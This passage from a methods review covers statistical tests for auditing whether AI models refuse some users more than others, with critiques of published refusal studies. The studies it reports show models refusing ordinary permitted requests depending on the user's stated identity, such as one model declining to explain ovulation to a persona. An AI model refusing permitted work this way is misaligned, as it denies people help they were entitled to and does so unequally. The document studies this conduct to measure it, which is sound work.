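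For errors, a system may supply a probability, since many language models can attach a confidence score to an answer. Feng's test can use that score directly, but it then checks only whether the scores are calibrated. An assistant that is right 90% of the time in English and 70% of the time in Portuguese, and reports exactly those confidences, is calibrated for both groups. To test for the gap in accuracy, the auditor still needs a common reference rate.

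### Errors that cancel

The test can detect an unnamed group only if the features given to the residual models contain some information about which cases belong to it. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time. All its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. An auditor who looks only at the confidence scores finds nothing wrong, but one who also knows which questions involve converting units can predict every mistake.

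They measured the effect in a simulation with two equally common subgroups. In one version, the confidence scores were 5 percentage points too low for one subgroup and 5 points too high for the other, so the errors cancelled at each level of confidence. In the other version, the scores were distorted in the same way for both subgroups. The table gives the share of 2,000 simulated audits, each with 500 prompts, in which a test at the 5% level rejected the null hypothesis.

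| Features in the test | Opposite errors in two subgroups | Same distortion for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 5% | 68% |
| Subgroup only | 65% | 5% |
| Both | 44% | 56% |

The tests are working correctly in the two cells with 5% entries. Each test's null hypothesis is that the errors average zero along its particular features, and in those cells the hypothesis is true, so more data would not help. With 2,000 prompts, the confidence-only test still rejected opposite errors only 6% of the time, while the test with both features rejected 98% of the time. Including both features lets the test detect either kind of error, but gives it somewhat less power than using only the right one.

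With suitable features, a test can find a problem that nobody expected. When Dey and colleagues audited real models, they trained decision trees on one set of prompts and tested the resulting groups on another. In one group, a Qwen model's answers had an average confidence of 92%, but only 1% were correct. Almost all of these answers had been cut off at the maximum length of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers had not listed unfinished answers as a group, but they had recorded each answer's length, which the trees needed to isolate them.

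Whether the test detects a group depends on the form of the residual model as well as its inputs. Kearns and colleagues imagine a system that accepts all black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, men, women, black people and white people are each accepted half of the time. A residual model that adds up one effect for race and one for gender therefore predicts zero for everybody. Even a decision tree can miss the pattern, because a first split on either trait doesn't improve its predictions. The auditor has to include the combination of race and gender as an input or use a model that can find it.

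### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Computer scientists have a name for what such a test examines. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, call a predictor f *multiaccurate* for a class C of functions if, for every function c in the class, the average of

c(x) × (f(x) − y)

is at most a small number α. If c is a 0-or-1 column for a group, this is the level test's T for that group, divided by the number of records and with the sign reversed. A level test that uses a single reference rate is therefore a test of whether that rate is multiaccurate for the listed groups. Feng's test searches a much larger class, which the residual models generate.

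*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a stricter requirement, *multicalibration*, under which predictions must be right within each group at each predicted value. Suppose a model predicts 10% for half of a group whose true risk is 20%, and 40% for the other half, whose true risk is 30%. The errors cancel, so the model is accurate for the group on average but not calibrated within it. Feng's test can detect this because the residual models receive the prediction as an input, which is also how it could find patients with a predicted risk above 40%. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) discusses an intermediate requirement, multiaccuracy plus calibration across the whole population. If an auditor uses one reference rate for all refusals, these distinctions disappear because there is only one predicted value.

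The class C can include groups whose defining trait is missing from the data. Kim and colleagues improved a model's accuracy for minority groups without using data on who belonged to them. This worked because other features were correlated with membership. The same approach could help with chat logs that don't record age or gender, although the auditor might find a group defined by browser and wording without knowing who its members are. The choice of features also mattered. When Kim and colleagues audited a system that guessed gender from photographs, a separately trained summary of each image worked better than the system's own internal features. Dominique and colleagues relied partly on internal features of the skin cancer models, so they may have missed some errors.

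### Why no audit can search every group

An auditor has to restrict C to groups that can be described by a rule and checked on new records. Kearns and colleagues point out that any system that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it made mistakes about. If C contained every possible group, the search would find unfairness in every such system, and the auditor would learn nothing from the result.

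If small groups count for less, the main obstacle to checking every group is computation rather than data. The number of records the auditor needs to estimate the rates of all 2ᵈ groups that *d* traits can define then grows in proportion to *d*, not to 2ᵈ. Six traits gave the company 5,399 groups, which a computer can check one by one, but 40 yes-or-no traits give about 10¹⁹, because a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each trait.

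A learning algorithm can search for an unfairly treated group without checking each group. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a group is equivalent to learning to predict the system's decisions from people's traits slightly better than chance. If a rule can predict who gets refused, either the people it picks out or the people it leaves out have an unusual refusal rate. But this kind of learning is intractable in the worst case, even for groups defined by simple combinations such as "older and Portuguese-speaking and on the free plan", so no known algorithm is guaranteed to find such a group in a reasonable time whenever one exists.

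Worst cases may be rare in practice. Kearns and colleagues used fast regression methods to search for groups defined by 18 attributes in a data set on crime in US communities, and found unfairly treated groups that checks of single attributes could miss. Feng's residual models are the same kind of shortcut. Testing on separate records protects against false alarms when the models find a group. If they find none, there may still be an affected group that was too hard for them to learn.

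## What have group-by-group and joint tests found in AI systems?

Researchers have found large differences in how often some language models refuse different kinds of user, and no large differences in others. Nearly all of these researchers compared groups one at a time, without correcting for the number of comparisons. Joint tests are rarer, and neither of the two most informative concerns refusals. One concerns the feed of the social media platform X, and the other concerns the personality traits that models attribute to people. None of these studies applied the trial form of the score-residual test to a log of refusals.

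### Refusals after a self-description

Studies of refusals usually put a short biography in front of a request and vary who the user appears to be. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, did this with 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4 and Llama 3-8B refused fewer than 2% of the questions whoever seemed to be asking. Claude (Claude 3 Opus, according to Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking*) refused 3.6% when there was no biography, and its other rates depended on the user:

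| Claude's refusals | More education | Less education |
|---|---|---|
| User from the US | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Foreign user | 3.8% | 10.9% |

Neither trait made much difference by itself. If their effects added up, less educated foreign users would have a refusal rate of 3.8 + 3.0 − 3.3 = 3.5%, but the actual rate was three times that. An auditor who compared only single traits would notice a problem but misjudge which users it affected. With equal numbers of the four kinds of user, the rate would be 7.0% for less educated users and 3.5% for more educated ones, which would wrongly suggest that less educated Americans were affected too.

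Chance can't explain this gap. Even if each rate came from a single pass through the questions, 10.9% and 3.6% would be more than eight standard errors apart, enough to remain significant after correcting for any realistic number of comparisons. The individual accuracy results are harder to interpret. Three of the paper's tables contain 96 comparisons of accuracy with and without a biography, with a significance cut-off as loose as 0.1 and no mention of a correction. They mark 46 differences as significant, while chance alone would produce about ten. Most of the 46 are therefore probably real, but the tables don't show which. The largest difference is hard to doubt, since Claude answered 96% of the science questions correctly without a biography and 69% with the biography of a less educated Iranian.

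The biographies are a bigger worry than the number of tests. Language models wrote most of them, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that they exaggerate stereotypes. One describes a man from a Russian village who likes fishing and folk music. Claude declined to tell a user with this biography when ovulation occurs, partly because the question had nothing to do with those hobbies. A refusal like that is a response to the details of one biography as much as to nationality or schooling.

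Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, came closer to a joint test. They sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, with biographies that revealed the user's politics, age, race, gender or favourite American football team. The distinct requests included 45 for censored information and 60 for political arguments, half left-wing and half right-wing. Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model had refused for some users and not others. This makes differences easier to find, but the resulting refusal rates don't describe ordinary use.

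Users' politics had the largest effect on refusals. GPT-3.5 refused 76% of right-wing requests from liberals and 44% from conservatives. For left-wing requests, it refused 40% from liberals and 68% from conservatives.

For each category of identity, Li and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which tests whether the average refusal rate differs between any of the groups. Their test for race, for example, covers four groups with one p-value. They ran 12 such tests, one for each combination of four identity categories and three types of request, and nine had p-values below 0.05. They mention no correction for multiple testing. Judging by the published F-statistics, six results would remain significant at a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0042: politics for both kinds of political request, and age and race for both censored-information and right-wing requests. The two gender results with p-values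 below 0.05 would no longer be significant.

The study also compared two sets of biographies of Black users with each other, and did the same for White users, a useful check that few other studies include. On requests for censored information, refusals differed significantly between sets that described the same race. Each identity had only five biographies, so some of the apparent effect of race on these refusals may come from the particular biographies.

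Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 refused liberals and conservatives at similar average rates when they asked for censored information (p = 0.18), and concluded that politics didn't matter there. But they also tested whether the gap between the two groups depended on the question, and that p-value was far below 0.01. GPT-3.5 refused liberals more often on some questions and conservatives more often on others, so the gaps nearly cancelled in the average. This dependence on the question is an effect difference, with the identity signal as the treatment and the question as the trait.

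The paper's title refers to another finding, that Los Angeles Chargers fans had the highest refusal rate for all three types of request. One of the 32 teams has to rank first, so assessing this finding would require a test based on the maximum refusal rate across teams. The agreement across request types is weaker evidence than it looks because all three used the same biographies.

The widest gaps come from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. In *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked it to classify the person in each of 630 photographs as female or male. They did this under 21 conditions. In one, the user gave no self-description, and in the other 20, the user stated a race and a gender identity.

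| Race stated by the user | Refusals, transgender user | Refusals, non-binary user |
|---|---|---|
| White | 56% | 30% |
| Asian | 46% | 39% |
| Black | 40% | 40% |
| Hispanic | 38% | 25% |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 32% | 18% |

Users who called themselves men or women had much lower rates. The journal version, *Refusal as Silence* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reports the same main finding. The draft compares the 20 rates without mentioning a correction for multiple comparisons, but this hardly matters for gaps this wide. The effects of gender identity and race also aren't additive. Among White users, transgender users had a rate 26 points higher than non-binary users, but among Black users the two groups had about the same rate.

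It is less clear whether these refusals count as worse service, because someone who has just said they are non-binary may not want a model to sort faces into two genders for them. The pattern also changed with the task. When Luo and colleagues asked GPT-4V which features of an image it associated with a gender, it refused about 32% of the time when users gave no self-description and about 25% of the time when they described themselves as transgender.

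### Differences between models, tasks and wordings

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, argue that earlier work overestimated the effect of identity because it varied little else. They tested 15 personas on 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and also varied the prompt wording in nine ways. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive a text is. To keep the number of prompts manageable, the researchers drew ten random combinations of persona and wording for each text, which gave about 127,000 prompts per model.

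The choice of model affected refusal rates most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. On the offensiveness task, Llama2-13B refused 87% of prompts and Qwen2.5-32B refused none. Across models and tasks, the average refusal rate was 14.7% for a Black persona, 12.3% for a White persona and 4.2% for an able-bodied persona. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused much less than older ones, but the Gemma 2 models refused more than their predecessors.

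The answer format could determine whether an audit detected a gap. Gemma2-9B refused 40% of offensiveness prompts when it could answer freely, but almost none when it had to give only a label. An auditor who used only the label format would have found little or no difference in refusal rates between personas, because the model rarely refused.

These prompts told the model itself to take on the persona, so the results are only indirect evidence about how it treats users. Some refusals were objections to playing the role.

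Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues summarised their data with a logistic regression that gives each persona a single coefficient for all 16 models, so it can't show that the models differed in which personas they refused most. Llama models refused Black and White personas most, while Qwen1.5-32B refused non-binary and transgender ones most. The trial test would suit these data. It would show whether refusals fell more for some personas than for others between Llama 2 and Llama 3, with the change of model as the treatment and the personas as the traits.

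In the career-advice audit by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, neither model refused any of the eight identities, so the researchers examined the tone of the answers. They compared all 28 pairs of identities on four measures, such as how often the model hedged, in both models. About 11 of these 224 comparisons would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The researchers published the pairs with the largest differences in sentiment and hedging, and the smallest p-value among these is 0.012. A Bonferroni correction for the 28 pairs on just one measure in one model would lower the threshold to 0.0018. The researchers say they didn't correct the p-values and that the results need replication.

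| Study | Models | Comparisons | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3-8B | 96 for accuracy in three tables, plus refusal rates for four kinds of user | None mentioned |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 12 tests across groups, then pairs of groups | None mentioned |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-4V | 20 self-descriptions and a control | None mentioned in the draft |
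| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | 16 open models | 15 personas in each model and task, and one regression | None mentioned |
| Amiri-Margavi and colleagues | GPT-4, Llama 3.1-70B | 224 for tone | None, as the researchers state |

Every model in the table dates from 2024 or earlier. The studies show that refusals can depend heavily on who seems to be asking, but they don't show how often this happens in models released in 2026. They also test signals about the user that researchers wrote, rather than requests from real users.

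### The audit of X

The audit of X by Morosini and colleagues is a rare case in which separate and joint tests on the same data gave conflicting results. The researchers ran 1,120 accounts from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. GPT-4o controlled the accounts, and each followed one of 14 personas with set demographics and political views. Each persona had 80 accounts. Twenty had profiles that matched the persona, and in three other sets of 20 the researchers changed the age, gender or location that X could see or infer. They assigned the profiles at random. The accounts saw more than 200,000 posts in total.

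Each account read both of X's feeds, the algorithmic "For You" and the chronological "Following", which shows posts from followed accounts. Toxic posts were 39% more common in "For You" than in "Following". They were 80% more common for left-leaning personas and 4% less common for right-leaning ones, though chance could explain the 4% decrease. Right-leaning posts were over 20% more common in "For You" for both kinds of persona. Left-leaning posts were 17% less common there for right-leaning personas, with no clear change for left-leaning ones. Most of these differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but they don't isolate X's response to political identity. The profiles didn't state the personas' politics, so X could only infer them from what the accounts followed and liked.

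Morosini and colleagues studied the profile signals by measuring how much more of each type of content an account saw each day in "For You" than in "Following". They first assumed that each signal had the same effect on every persona. Three signals and six types of content gave 18 tests. Two had p-values below 0.05, and about one would be expected by chance. In those tests, an older profile raised the difference for toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered it for polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither effect was significant after the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

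They then gave each persona its own effect for each signal, which makes 42 coefficients per type of content, and tested all 42 together with an F-test. Both analyses allow for repeated measurements of the same account. All six joint tests rejected the null hypothesis, both before and after the correction.

| Type of content | Smallest p-value with one effect for all personas | Joint F-statistic | Joint p-value |
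|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.131 | 2.02 | below 0.001 |
| Political | 0.142 | 1.93 | below 0.001 |
| From authors with many followers | 0.334 | 1.93 | below 0.001 |
| Toxic | 0.031 | 1.89 | below 0.001 |
| Right-leaning | 0.102 | 1.57 | 0.011 |
| Polarising | 0.024 | 1.49 | 0.022 |

Like the quadratic statistic, an F-test sums squared effects, so effects in opposite directions can't cancel. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responds to the same signal differently for different users, and describe the joint tests as rejecting "homogeneity".

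The null hypothesis of these F-tests is that all 42 effects are zero, not that they are equal. If X showed one percentage point more toxic content to every account with an older profile, the response would be the same for everyone, but with enough data the F-test would reject because the effect isn't zero.

The signs of the individual effects can be misleading in the same way. The regression compares each changed profile with the persona's original, and the change made some personas older and others younger. Even if the system responded to age identically for every persona, the effects would therefore be positive for some and negative for others.

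The conclusion is probably still right. The 18 pooled tests line up the directions (older with older, urban with urban) and found little, so a uniform response can't account for much of the joint result. A rough calculation supports this. An F-statistic multiplied by the number of coefficients, here 42, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. For left-leaning content, the product is 2.02 × 42 = 85. The pooled p-values imply that uniform effects of the three signals contribute only about 4. The remaining 81, with 39 degrees of freedom, still has a p-value well below 0.001. For polarising content, 63 minus 7 leaves 56, and the p-value rises from 0.022 to about 0.04. A direct test of equal effects would settle whether the conclusion is right.

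Tested individually, 26 of the 252 effects had p-values below 0.05, compared with 12.6 expected by chance. This evidence is weakened because the tests are not independent. The three signals for each persona share the same 20 unchanged accounts, so if those accounts happened to see unusually few toxic posts, all three changed profiles would appear to raise toxicity. Some types of content also overlap, since every right-leaning post is political. Morosini and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory and rely on the joint tests instead.

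### Combinations that exceed the sum of their parts

Many audits call a combination of traits especially disadvantaged if it fares worse than each trait alone. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM GerryMandering* that this criterion produces many false findings.

Researchers asked 14 models, including the recent Gemma 4 E4B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to rate 10,000 invented Indian people on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression. Each description included a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic status, religion and caste. The researchers tested all 738 pairs of values, such as transgender and queer, that at least 50 descriptions shared. The ratings measure what a model attributes to a person it reads about, so the study is useful to an auditor for its method but provides no evidence on refusals or the treatment of users.

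Suppose a model gives women 3 extra points for anxiety and Muslims 4 extra points for depression. If the two effects just add up, a Muslim woman gets both and is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference person. The usual criterion reports a special disadvantage because she is further away than either trait alone would put her, even though the traits don't interact. In simulated data without any interaction, 75% of pairs met this criterion. Opposite effects cause the reverse error, because they bring the combination back towards the average and can hide a real interaction.

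Rahul and colleagues compare each pair with an *additive baseline* instead. They fit a regression with one coefficient for every value of every trait and no interaction terms. For each pair, they average the residuals of the people who have both values and measure the length of the result:

δ = ‖ average of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) over people with both values ‖

Here yᵢ is the list of scores the model gave person i, and ŷᵢ is what the regression predicts. For the Muslim woman in the example, δ is zero.

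They also needed to know how large δ would be by chance. A common approach is to shuffle identities among people while leaving the answers in place. But this removes the effects of single traits as well as combinations, so it simulates an AI model that ignores identity altogether, and almost any pair of influential traits looks unusual by comparison. The permutation test for trials avoids this problem when its statistical model includes the main effects, because it shuffles traits against residuals that already have those effects removed.

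Rahul and colleagues use a *Freedman–Lane null*, which keeps the single-trait effects and removes only the interactions:

1. Split each person's scores into the additive prediction and the residual.
2. Flip the sign of the residual with probability ½ and add it back to the prediction.
3. Refit the regression to the new data and recalculate δ for all 738 pairs.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, noting the largest standardised δ each time.

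If the prediction for someone's anxiety is 6 and the model gave 8, the artificial score is either 8 or 4. An interaction pushes the residuals of everyone in a pair in the same direction, and random flips cancel that push. A pair counts as a finding only if its standardised δ exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima, which makes this a version of the maximum statistic. (The original Freedman–Lane method shuffles the residuals, while this version flips their signs.)

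The researchers tried the methods on simulated data with no interactions, where every finding is a false alarm, and then on data with added interactions of known size.

| Distance measured from | Reference distribution | Data sets with a false alarm | False alarms per data set | Added interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | Shuffled identities | 100% | 66.1 | 48% |
| Overall average | Freedman–Lane | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% |
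| Additive baseline | Freedman–Lane | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% |

The paper highlights the drop from 66.1 false alarms to 0.09, but the two methods being compared differ in both the distance and the reference distribution. The middle row separates the effects of these changes. Replacing the shuffle removes the false alarms even with the old distance, and then using the additive baseline makes the test much better at finding real interactions. The new method's family-wise error rate was 8.7%, somewhat above its 5% target.

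Error control got worse when the researchers rounded the simulated answers to whole numbers, as on a real questionnaire. The new method then raised a false alarm in 20% of 150 data sets, while four published alternatives did so in 73% to 100%. Rounding can create interactions that the underlying scores don't have. Suppose those scores are 2.2 for people with neither trait, 2.4 for people with one and 2.6 for people with both. Each trait adds 0.2, but the scores round to 2, 2 and 3, as if only the combination mattered. In an average simulated data set, rounding shifted about 3 of the 738 pairs enough that the method could detect them.

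On the real answers, the method found interactions in an average of 22 pairs (3.0%) per model across the 13 smaller open models. The usual criterion with shuffled identities found 52, and only about nine pairs appeared on both lists. Rounding could explain a few of the 22 but not most. Gender identity combined with sexual orientation produced the most findings in every model. For example, a typical model gave queer transgender people anxiety scores 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the two labels separately predicted. Rewording the prompts weakened or removed this difference in most models. When the researchers drew a new sample of people, only about half of all the flagged pairs reappeared.

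The main test skipped 47 combinations of caste and economic status because each had fewer than 50 people. The researchers then changed only those two labels in otherwise identical descriptions, from Brahmin to Dalit and from rich to poor, and found a clear interaction in 12 of the 13 models. Auditors who can write their own test requests can use the same approach for groups that are too rare in a log.

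An auditor of refusals could use the additive baseline, but that baseline already includes each trait's separate effect, so the test would miss any difference between groups defined by a single trait. It would detect only cases like Claude's refusals of less educated foreign users, where the two traits together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

The sign flips don't carry over well either, because they assume that a residual is as likely to be positive as negative. With a refusal rate of 4%, each refusal leaves a residual of 0.96 and each answer leaves −0.04, and there are 24 answers for every refusal. Flipping an answer's residual would also produce an artificial outcome of 0.08, which is neither a refusal nor an answer. The auditor could instead fit an additive model for the log-odds of refusal and draw new refusals from its predicted probabilities, which keeps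 the single-trait effects and always gives outcomes of 0 or 1.

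## What happens when the records are not independent?

When records are correlated, the score-residual test rejects the null hypothesis too often because it treats each record as separate evidence. So far, the company's log has held one request from each of 48,000 users. If it instead held 20 requests from each of 2,400 users, a test at the 5% level could report a difference 37% of the time for a trait that has no effect. Testing the same system every week causes a similar problem, because each test is another chance of a false alarm.

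### What shuffling assumes

The permutation test is valid only if, when no trait matters, every shuffled pairing of traits and residuals was as likely as the real one. This holds when the residuals are *exchangeable*, meaning that rearranging them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, note that exchangeability is slightly weaker than independence, because it allows correlated residuals as long as every pair has the same correlation. A log usually fails even this condition, because two requests from one user tend to have more in common than requests from two different users.

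Suppose two free users and two paying users each send the same request twice. The assistant refuses all four requests from the free users and answers all four from the paying users. Shuffling the group labels across the eight records gives a p-value of 0.029, the same as for age in the trial of eight patients. But each user's second request only repeated the first. Shuffling the labels across the four users instead gives a p-value of 0.33, because two of the six possible labelings are as extreme as the real one.

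Chen and colleagues didn't face this problem, because each patient in their simulated trials contributed one outcome.

### How deployed systems break the assumption

Repeat users can account for most of a log. In Kireyev's largest sample, 92.9% of the 36,410 conversations came from an internet address that appeared more than once. Some of the repetition was a response to refusals. One user pasted in the same jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards) twice in a month, and the model refused it once and answered it once. When users retry after a refusal, the number of records depends on the outcome, because each retry adds a record and often another refusal. An assistant with memory links a user's sessions even more closely, because what it stores in one session can affect its replies in all later ones.

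Strangers also send near-identical prompts, such as a jailbreak that circulates online or a homework question. Refusals can depend on small features that such prompts share. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit that included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, prompts containing forty digits were never refused when the digits were close together but were refused 44% of the time when the digits were separated by spaces. If one group of users happened to copy its prompts from a source that used spaces, the assistant would seem to treat that group worse.

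A single change by the operator can shift thousands of records at once. If a filter update makes the assistant refuse questions about medicine doses, every user who asks such a question that week is affected. Rates can also drift without a new model. In Kireyev's largest sample, the refusal rate tripled from 8.4% to 25.4% in four months within one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo.

### The design effect

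Let each residual have variance σ², and let any two residuals from the same user have correlation ρ. The sum of a user's m residuals then has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the residuals were independent, it would be mσ². The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sampled several people from each neighbourhood, and applies it to texts by the same writer. The correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between users. Because ρ is a correlation between residuals, it is smaller if the auditor's model already accounts for what users ask about.

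With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 48,000 records carry as much information about a user trait as 10,000 independent ones. The true standard deviation of T, the sum the test computes for each trait, is √4.8 = 2.19 times what the test assumes. The usual cut-off of 1.96 standard deviations is therefore only 1.96/2.19 = 0.89 true standard deviations, so the test flags a difference by chance alone 37% of the time.

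| Requests per user | Within-user correlation | Design effect | Independent records with the same information | False alarms in a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 48,000 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.022 | 1.4 | 33,900 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 10,000 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.022 | 3.2 | 15,100 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 2,300 | 67% |

*RefusalBench* (2026), a study of biological research prompts, found a correlation of 0.022 between refusals of the same prompt. With 100 records per cluster, even this small correlation raises the false-alarm rate to 27%.

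A global test can make this much worse, because it adds up the error in each variance along with the evidence from each trait. Each of the six traits in the company's log has one fewer column than it has categories, for a total of 14 columns. Without any real differences, the quadratic statistic should average 14 and exceed 23.7 only 5% of the time. If all six traits are fixed for each user, a design effect of 4.8 raises the average to 67, and the test rejects about 99% of the time.

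A correct test has to allow for the larger variance, which reduces its power. If 120 of the 2,400 users speak Portuguese, the chance of detecting their one-point difference in refusals falls from 66% to about 22%.

*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) provides a real case with almost the same numbers. Żatuchin, of the company Rankfor.AI, asked four AI systems to recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers. Each of 120 prompts produced 20 answers, five from each system. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258 in whether they named a person, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. In nine pairs of translated prompts, the systems named someone in 36.7% of answers to English prompts and 15.6% of answers in the local language. The p-value for this difference was 0.074 after accounting for the clustering,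 but would be about 0.000005 if the 360 answers were independent.

Repeat users increase the standard error more when some users send far more requests than others. If 1,000 users send one request each and one user sends 1,000, the average is about two requests per user. But the m in the formula should be Σm²/Σm, which is about 500, because half of all requests come from the heavy user. In one of Kireyev's samples, 10,130 users had about three conversations each on average, yet accounting for repeat users made the standard error 6.55 times larger, a design effect of 43. An increase that large is possible only if a few users dominate the estimate. In that sample, a refusal appeared to raise the probability that users continued by 8.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.0 to 10.3 before the correction and from −5.9 to 22.2 after it.

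The design effect applies in full only to traits that stay the same across a user's records. If everyone sent half of their requests from a phone and half from a computer, each user's general tendency to be refused would cancel out of the comparison between devices. With a within-user correlation of 0.2, a test at the 5% level would then reject slightly too rarely, about 3% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to a randomised version change. If the company assigns each *request* to a version at random, a user's treatment residuals have random signs, and the user's general tendency doesn't make them correlated. If it assigns each *user* to one version, the user's treatment residuals all have the same sign and the full design effect applies.

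### Remedies for repeated users

The auditor can shuffle whole users, keeping each user's residuals together and exchanging only the sets of traits. This needs no estimate of ρ. In *Multi-level block permutation*, Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) allow swaps only between blocks of the same size and internal correlation. A user with three requests couldn't swap traits with a user who has 300, and the heaviest users might have nobody to swap with. They warn that this restriction can reduce power. Ignoring it is reasonable if the number of requests is unrelated to the traits. But if paying users send far more requests than free users, their totals also vary more, and shuffling can give a wrong estimate of how much T varies by chance.

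A **cluster-robust variance** replaces the test's usual variance for T with

V = Σ over users of (Σ over the user's records of (xᵢ − x̄)sᵢ)²

Adding up a user's terms before squaring them accounts for any correlation between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) compares the result to a sliding scale. A user whose records are all alike counts as one observation, and if the records are unrelated, the result is about the same as the ordinary formula gives.

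Clusters can also overlap, because a record belongs to both a user and a family of similar prompts. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had this overlap because up to 2,700 invented people each answered up to 116 survey questions. When the researchers clustered by both person and question, the large effects of ideology remained, but several small effects of race and age were no longer significant. Kireyev had no user identifiers for some models and clustered on near-identical prompts instead. In the sample with the 6.55-fold increase, clustering on prompts gave an interval from 0.3 to 16.0, which would still have counted as significant. An auditor who clusters only on users or only on prompts can therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

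The simplest remedy is to keep one record per user, but this leaves the company with 2,400 records from a log that is as informative as 10,000 independent ones. Using each user's average residual keeps the rest of the information about user traits, at least when users send similar numbers of requests. Both approaches count a person with 500 requests the same as a person with one, so they measure how the typical user fares rather than how often the assistant refuses the typical request. Neither removes the correlation between users who send the same prompt.

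A **random-effect model** gives each user a personal shift in the log-odds of refusal and assumes the shifts come from a common distribution, usually a normal one. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) explain that these models use *partial pooling*, which pulls a user's estimate towards the average more strongly when the user has few records. They caution that the assumed distribution affects the result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a similar model for prompts, in which each prompt family has its own probability of a harmful reply, and calls the design effect a first approximation to this model.

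Random effects can also bring back the zero-sum trap. If every user had a free intercept, each user's residuals would sum to zero, and T would be zero for every user trait. Partial pooling weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.2, a linear random-effect model absorbs 20 × 0.2/4.8 = 83% of each user's average deviation, so a test that shuffles the remaining residuals record by record would have little power. The auditor should instead test the group's coefficient within the model, or calculate the residuals without the random effects.

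Clustering also matters in the search for unnamed groups. If a user's requests are in both halves of a split log, a residual model can learn that user's habits in one half and seem to confirm them in the other. All of a user's records should go into the same half.

### When a whole language shares one shock

All these remedies assume the log contains many independent users. Suppose a prompt that the assistant refuses becomes popular in Brazil for a month. The refusal rate among Portuguese speakers rises, and collecting more of their requests wouldn't average the rise away.

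If such events move a language's monthly refusal rate with a standard deviation of τ, the variance of the observed rate among n speakers is

τ² + σ²/n

Adding users shrinks only the second term. For 2,400 Portuguese speakers and a rate of 4%, chance differences between individuals give a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. If τ is 0.5 points, the true standard error is √(0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.64 points. With 2.4 million speakers, the standard error from chance differences falls to 0.013 points, but the true standard error is still 0.5. In a test that assumed independence, an ordinary shock would appear as a deviation of about 40 standard errors. The correlation between two speakers that causes this is only 0.0007, far too small to notice in a sample of pairs.

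The test would correctly detect that Portuguese speakers met more refusals that month, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the assistant treats them worse in general or that an update released that month was the cause.

Shuffling users doesn't help, because it scatters Portuguese speakers among the other languages and breaks up the shock they share. Keeping one record per user doesn't help either, because the Portuguese speakers still share the shock. The auditor could shuffle whole languages, but the log has only five, so Portuguese would have the most extreme rate by chance one time in five and the p-value could never be below 0.2. A random effect for language would have to estimate the spread of shocks from only five values, and with one month of data it couldn't separate a lasting disadvantage from a temporary one.

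A variance clustered by language fails badly when only one language is affected, because the estimated difference fits that language's average exactly. The language's residuals then sum to zero, so it adds nothing to the estimated variance. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated this problem with up to five treated units and 100 untreated ones, where the treatment had no effect. A robust test at the 5% level rejected 84% of the time with one treated unit, 35% with two, 22% with three and 15% with five. These were favourable conditions, with normally distributed data and equal variances.

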